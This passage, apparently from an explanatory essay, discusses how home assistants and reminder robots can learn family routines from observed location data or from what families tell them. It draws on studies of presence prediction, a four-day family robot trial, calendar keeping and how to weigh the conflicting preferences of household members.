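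One use Banovic and colleagues have in mind is helping people improve bad habits. That requires someone to decide which habits are bad. A father who gets home late every Thursday might be avoiding bath time or visiting his own father, and a program designed to correct his lateness would need information that distinguishes the two.

### How well people know their own schedules

The best direct comparison of asking with observing concerns a simpler question, whether someone is at home. In *Learning Time-Based Presence Probabilities*, Krumm and Brush (2011) asked 34 people in 11 households when they were usually home and collected their GPS data. The schedules people reported were not very accurate, and a schedule computed from the GPS data predicted their presence better.

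Part of the advantage is probably that the computed schedule gives a probability of being home at each time, while people filling in a survey tend to name one hour. Someone who gets home at any time between five and seven and writes down six will be wrong on most days. Krumm and Brush also tested a method based on driving time, since a person an hour's drive away cannot be home in ten minutes. Their own method did better, and they then combined the two.

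A question about a typical week invites people to leave out whatever varies, so the result does not show that people are bad at describing their days. Davidoff's finding that 40% of events were routine also came from asking people, but the interviewers asked every night about plans that were still fresh. SLaTe-PRO's questions about breakfast today or dinner soon avoid the problem in the same way.

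A wrong survey answer can also be informative. If a man reports that he gets home at six and GPS data show him arriving at seven, the GPS data are a better guide to when to turn on the heating. But his answer may reflect when he would like to be home, and software that discarded the survey as inaccurate would lose its only evidence of that preference.

### Ten families plan a robot's reminders

Unlike Davidoff, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) let families tell a robot what to do, as they describe in *Designing Robots for Families*. (The lead author is not the Xu of the fruit-on-the-bed benchmark.) They visited ten families near a university campus in the United States, each with at least one child aged 7 to 14. All the families had already expressed interest in the group's research.

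Each family received 20 cards, each naming a routine that parents in a previous survey had thought a robot could help with. The family picked about five that they felt comfortable describing in detail, and explained how they did each one or wanted to do it. Parents and children then worked out with the researchers how a robot could help. Some of them played the robot, moving through the house and deciding what it would need to detect. At the end of the visit, the researchers drove the robot around to map the rooms.

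Sixteen of the 20 cards concerned children, so unsurprisingly most of the chosen routines did too. Seven families picked the most popular routine, time limits on fun activities such as television and video games. Six chose the things children do after waking up, and five each chose brushing teeth before bed, a regular bedtime, and parents planning the day or week. The cards were based on what parents had wanted. Children might have included routines for their parents, such as limits on phone use.

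From notes on these sessions, Xu and colleagues identified four things that a robot must know before giving a reminder.

| What the robot must know | How families specified it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A short window, even for a fixed hour | Around 10 p.m. for bed |
| Place | One or more of a handful of rooms | The kitchen counter |
| Person | Usually a child, sometimes everyone | Phones away at meals, for the whole family |
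| State of the room | Someone is there, or is doing a particular thing | A child is using a tablet |

The time windows were a compromise, because the robot may be in another room when the child comes past if the window is too narrow, and the reminder may come when it no longer applies if the window is too wide. Families also discussed how long something should go on before the robot spoke, how often it could repeat itself, and when it should stop trying for the day. To give a reminder about toys on the floor, the robot would first have to see the mess and then find a child.

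The instruction "remind the children to tidy up" contains none of these details. The families could supply them, but did so over half an hour of conversation with researchers who knew what to ask. Acting out the robot's part probably helped, because it made people notice what they would otherwise have taken for granted.

### How the robot decided to speak

The researchers used Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, and connected it to a small computer that held each family's plan. One mother wanted her son and daughter to consider doing their homework separately if they were working together. The reminder was active from six to nine in the evening, and the robot handled it as follows:

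1. The scheduler, the part of the program that tracks the plan, sends the robot to the dining table, where the children usually work.
2. When the robot arrives, it takes a photograph.
3. A small program on the computer checks whether there are people in the picture. If it finds any, the computer sends the picture to GPT-4.1, which checks whether two children are doing homework.
4. If they are, the robot suggests that they separate.

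The robot therefore watched the family too, but only to find the right moment for something they had already requested, not to discover new routines. If the photograph showed the children building a model volcano together, the robot had no reason to speak and would not infer that they liked to work as a pair.

Family members could also check their reminders on the robot's screen, leave messages for one another, or switch on a privacy mode that lasted for a set time or the rest of the day. The robot entered this mode by itself after the last reminder each evening.

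### Four days at home

Eight of the ten families then lived with the robot for about four days. It gave them 77 reminders, apart from any it worked into conversation. It gave 49 after detecting a suitable moment, and people called up the other 28 on the screen. One family received 25 and another only two. The average was about two and a half per family per day, so the results come from few events. One family's robot never left its charging dock, and four others lost time because the robot failed to dock and ran out of power before anyone noticed.

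Members of six families said the robot reminded them of things they had to do, and members of five said it helped them finish on time. One boy checked with the robot, then went upstairs and brushed his teeth without his parents telling him to. The homework reminder also worked. The mother recalled that the children were grumpy and arguing between bouts of work when the robot rolled up and suggested that they separate.

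Other reminders went wrong because the robot misread the scene. It warned a boy about screen time while he and a friend were reading a book. The boy laughed and corrected it, and the robot asked which book they were reading. In another home, a closed door made a playroom look messier than it was, and the robot told a girl to clean up a room that was already fairly tidy. Xu and colleagues don't give an error rate, but they report that families were not very frustrated by these mistakes, though four days may be too short for frustration to build.

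More accurate vision would fix the problems with the book and the door, but it would not have helped the family that moved dinner to the patio for several nights, where the robot could not easily remind them about their phones. Another family's daughter fell ill, which changed her mornings and bedtimes and reduced the violin practice that the robot was supposed to encourage. In five of the eight homes, the family departed from its normal schedule within the four days, even though it had recently planned that schedule itself. This fits Davidoff and colleagues' finding that routine events are the minority.

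A spoken plan therefore goes out of date almost as quickly as a programmed one, but someone can amend it in a sentence. A parent could tell the robot that the violin can wait until Monday, whereas a program that learned from behaviour would detect a week without practice and have to infer whether the girl was ill or had given up.

### A neutral voice with the parents' message

Parents in seven families liked having the robot do some of the reminding. One mother said that her constant requests put her in "nagging parent mode", and that her children responded better to something friendly and fun. Another parent found that when the robot told her daughter to turn off the television, the girl laughed instead of refusing. The robot also stayed calm. When one boy argued about going to bed, it replied that it understood why he might not want to, and asked what would make it easier.

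Xu and colleagues describe the robot as a neutral communicator. Its tone was neutral, but most of its messages conveyed what parents wanted from their children. One mother was arguing with her son, who wanted to play instead of helping with dinner, when the robot came over with a reminder. Half joking, she asked whether it had anything to say about family cooperation, and it made a short speech about why cooperation matters. She appreciated the support, which put the robot on her side of the argument.

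Some children saw the limits of the robot's authority at once. When his mother and the robot both told him to go to bed, one boy said "shut up, robot". Another said the reminders did not motivate him much: "After all, it won't hit me... unless it tells my parents." A third boy usually used his tablet in the living room, but during the study he mostly used it in his bedroom upstairs, where the robot could not go. His parent suspected he was avoiding the screen-time reminders.

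That boy's move would badly mislead a program that learned from location. His tablet would appear in the bedroom every afternoon, so an assistant might reasonably infer that he preferred to be there and start warming the room for him. People also adapted to Mozer's house and to the Nest, but mostly to make the system work better, whereas this boy may have been trying to make it fail.

Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents when a reminder has no effect, because a robot cannot enforce anything. They add that this could change the roles of both robot and parent, and that it raises questions about sharing information within the household. If the robot reported to the parents of the boy in the bedroom, for example, its reminders would have more authority, but he would have a stronger reason to stay away from it, as would any child who had been enjoying its jokes.

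Even without reporting, the robot sometimes gave a message to the wrong person. In one home, a reminder for the mother went to her daughter. Another family had a nightly prompt asking the parents how well the children had behaved and whether the parents had rewarded them. It would be awkward if the robot asked the children instead.

### What families say and what they do

The two methods can produce opposite conclusions about the same household. Suppose parents want their children to watch at most an hour of television, but the children usually watch two and a half. A program that learned from the television's use would predict two and a half hours. If it also treated the household as one Boltzmann-rational person, it would infer that the household values the extra time. Parents who told a robot about the routine would ask for a reminder after an hour.

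A timetable learned from location data describes what happens, while one that parents tell a robot describes what they would like to happen. The parents' version is the useful one for reminders, because nobody needs a reminder for something that already happens reliably. If a child never brushes his teeth without prompting, his behaviour alone suggests that the household does not care about teeth. But an assistant choosing when to heat the water for the dishes should go by how long the family actually watches television.

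A family that tells an assistant its routines also gives it limited permission to act on them. In Xu and colleagues' study, adults consented, children gave spoken assent, and each family agreed where the robot could go and received a written copy of its plan. The families knew what the robot would do and roughly why. With a location model, people must agree to carry the sensor, but they cannot know in advance which of their habits the model will find. Family members can also use the location record to track one another, a problem that Alexa's device history already raises.

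However, people tell a machine only what they can put into words and are willing to share. These families chose routines that they felt comfortable describing to strangers. A couple who argue about money every Sunday evening would not have picked a card for that, even if there had been one, although a robot should avoid interrupting them in the kitchen then. Christine and Louise, the sisters-in-law who walked to school together, would not have thought to mention the knock on the door. The most popular cards covered tasks with a clear right answer, such as brushing teeth. A family that has a song for the walk upstairs might describe every bedtime task without mentioning the song.

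The studies do not show which method works better overall, because they measured different things. Davidoff's model predicted events that a location record can later confirm. Xu and colleagues interviewed families about how four days with a robot had felt, and several said the stay was too short to judge any change in their routines. These families were mostly white and had above-average incomes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that children's voices are underrepresented in their report.

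The two methods work well together. Location data could supply a draft of the weekly timetable, showing who usually drives where and how often that varies. The family could then correct the draft, which is much easier than writing one from scratch, and add what no phone could record, such as which arrangements they would like to change. Someone would have to decide who can make corrections.

### When family members disagree

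One person often speaks for a household without being chosen to. In *The Calendar is Crucial*, Neustaedter, Brush and Greenberg (2009) studied how 44 families kept their calendars and sorted them into three types by how much their members took part. In monocentric families one person does most of the calendar work, in pericentric families others help occasionally, and in polycentric families several people share it. In a monocentric home, an assistant that asks "the family" about its timetable will be asking one parent. That parent probably gives the most complete answer, but it includes their view of what everyone else should be doing.

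Observation does not avoid the problem, because behaviour reflects whoever got their way, as it did with the Taiwanese couple's water heater. In the television example, everyone might want two and a half hours, or the parents might want one hour and the children three, with the children winning most evenings and the television on for the same two and a half hours.

Inferring a separate reward function for each person would be an improvement, but it leaves the question of how to combine them. The obvious formula is a weighted sum:

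household value = (parent's weight × value to the parent) + (child's weight × value to the child)

Suppose turning the television off at eight is worth 3 to a mother and −4 to her son. With equal weights the total is −1, so the television stays on. If the mother's weight is twice her son's, the total is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and it goes off. No record of the family's evenings contains the right weights. A program could estimate weights from how past arguments ended, but it would then give the most weight to whoever is most stubborn.

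The two values are not really comparable either, because a program that uses the Boltzmann rule can mistake consistency for strength of feeling. A boy who fights for the television every night will appear to value it enormously. His mother, who is tired and gives in on some evenings, will appear to care less about his bedtime than she really does. Adding the two values assumes that a unit means the same for both people, which the program cannot verify from their behaviour.

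Most families would not want a formula to settle disagreements about the timetable. Parents are entitled to set a seven-year-old's bedtime, and a robot that gave the child an equal vote would not be helpful. Parents have a weaker claim to decide how a fourteen-year-old spends the evening, and one adult has no such claim over another. The assistant needs to know who is entitled to decide each matter, and it has to learn this from the family or from the customs around them.

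It would help if the assistant recorded who asked for each routine and whom it affects. A reminder that a father sets for himself raises no conflict. If he sets one for his daughter, the assistant could tell her that it came from him, so that she can take any objection to him. If he sets one for his wife, the assistant could ask her before starting it. When two adults disagree about a shared setting, the assistant could leave it unchanged and tell them both that they have asked for different things.

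The same record would make a learned timetable less likely to reinforce an unfair arrangement. If the mother has done 78% of the football pick-ups, software that fills in next month's calendar will put her name on every Tuesday. Both parents may find this convenient, but it gives the father less reason to offer to go. A calendar could instead use the same data to show how often each parent had gone and leave the driver blank, so the parents would have to decide whose turn it was.
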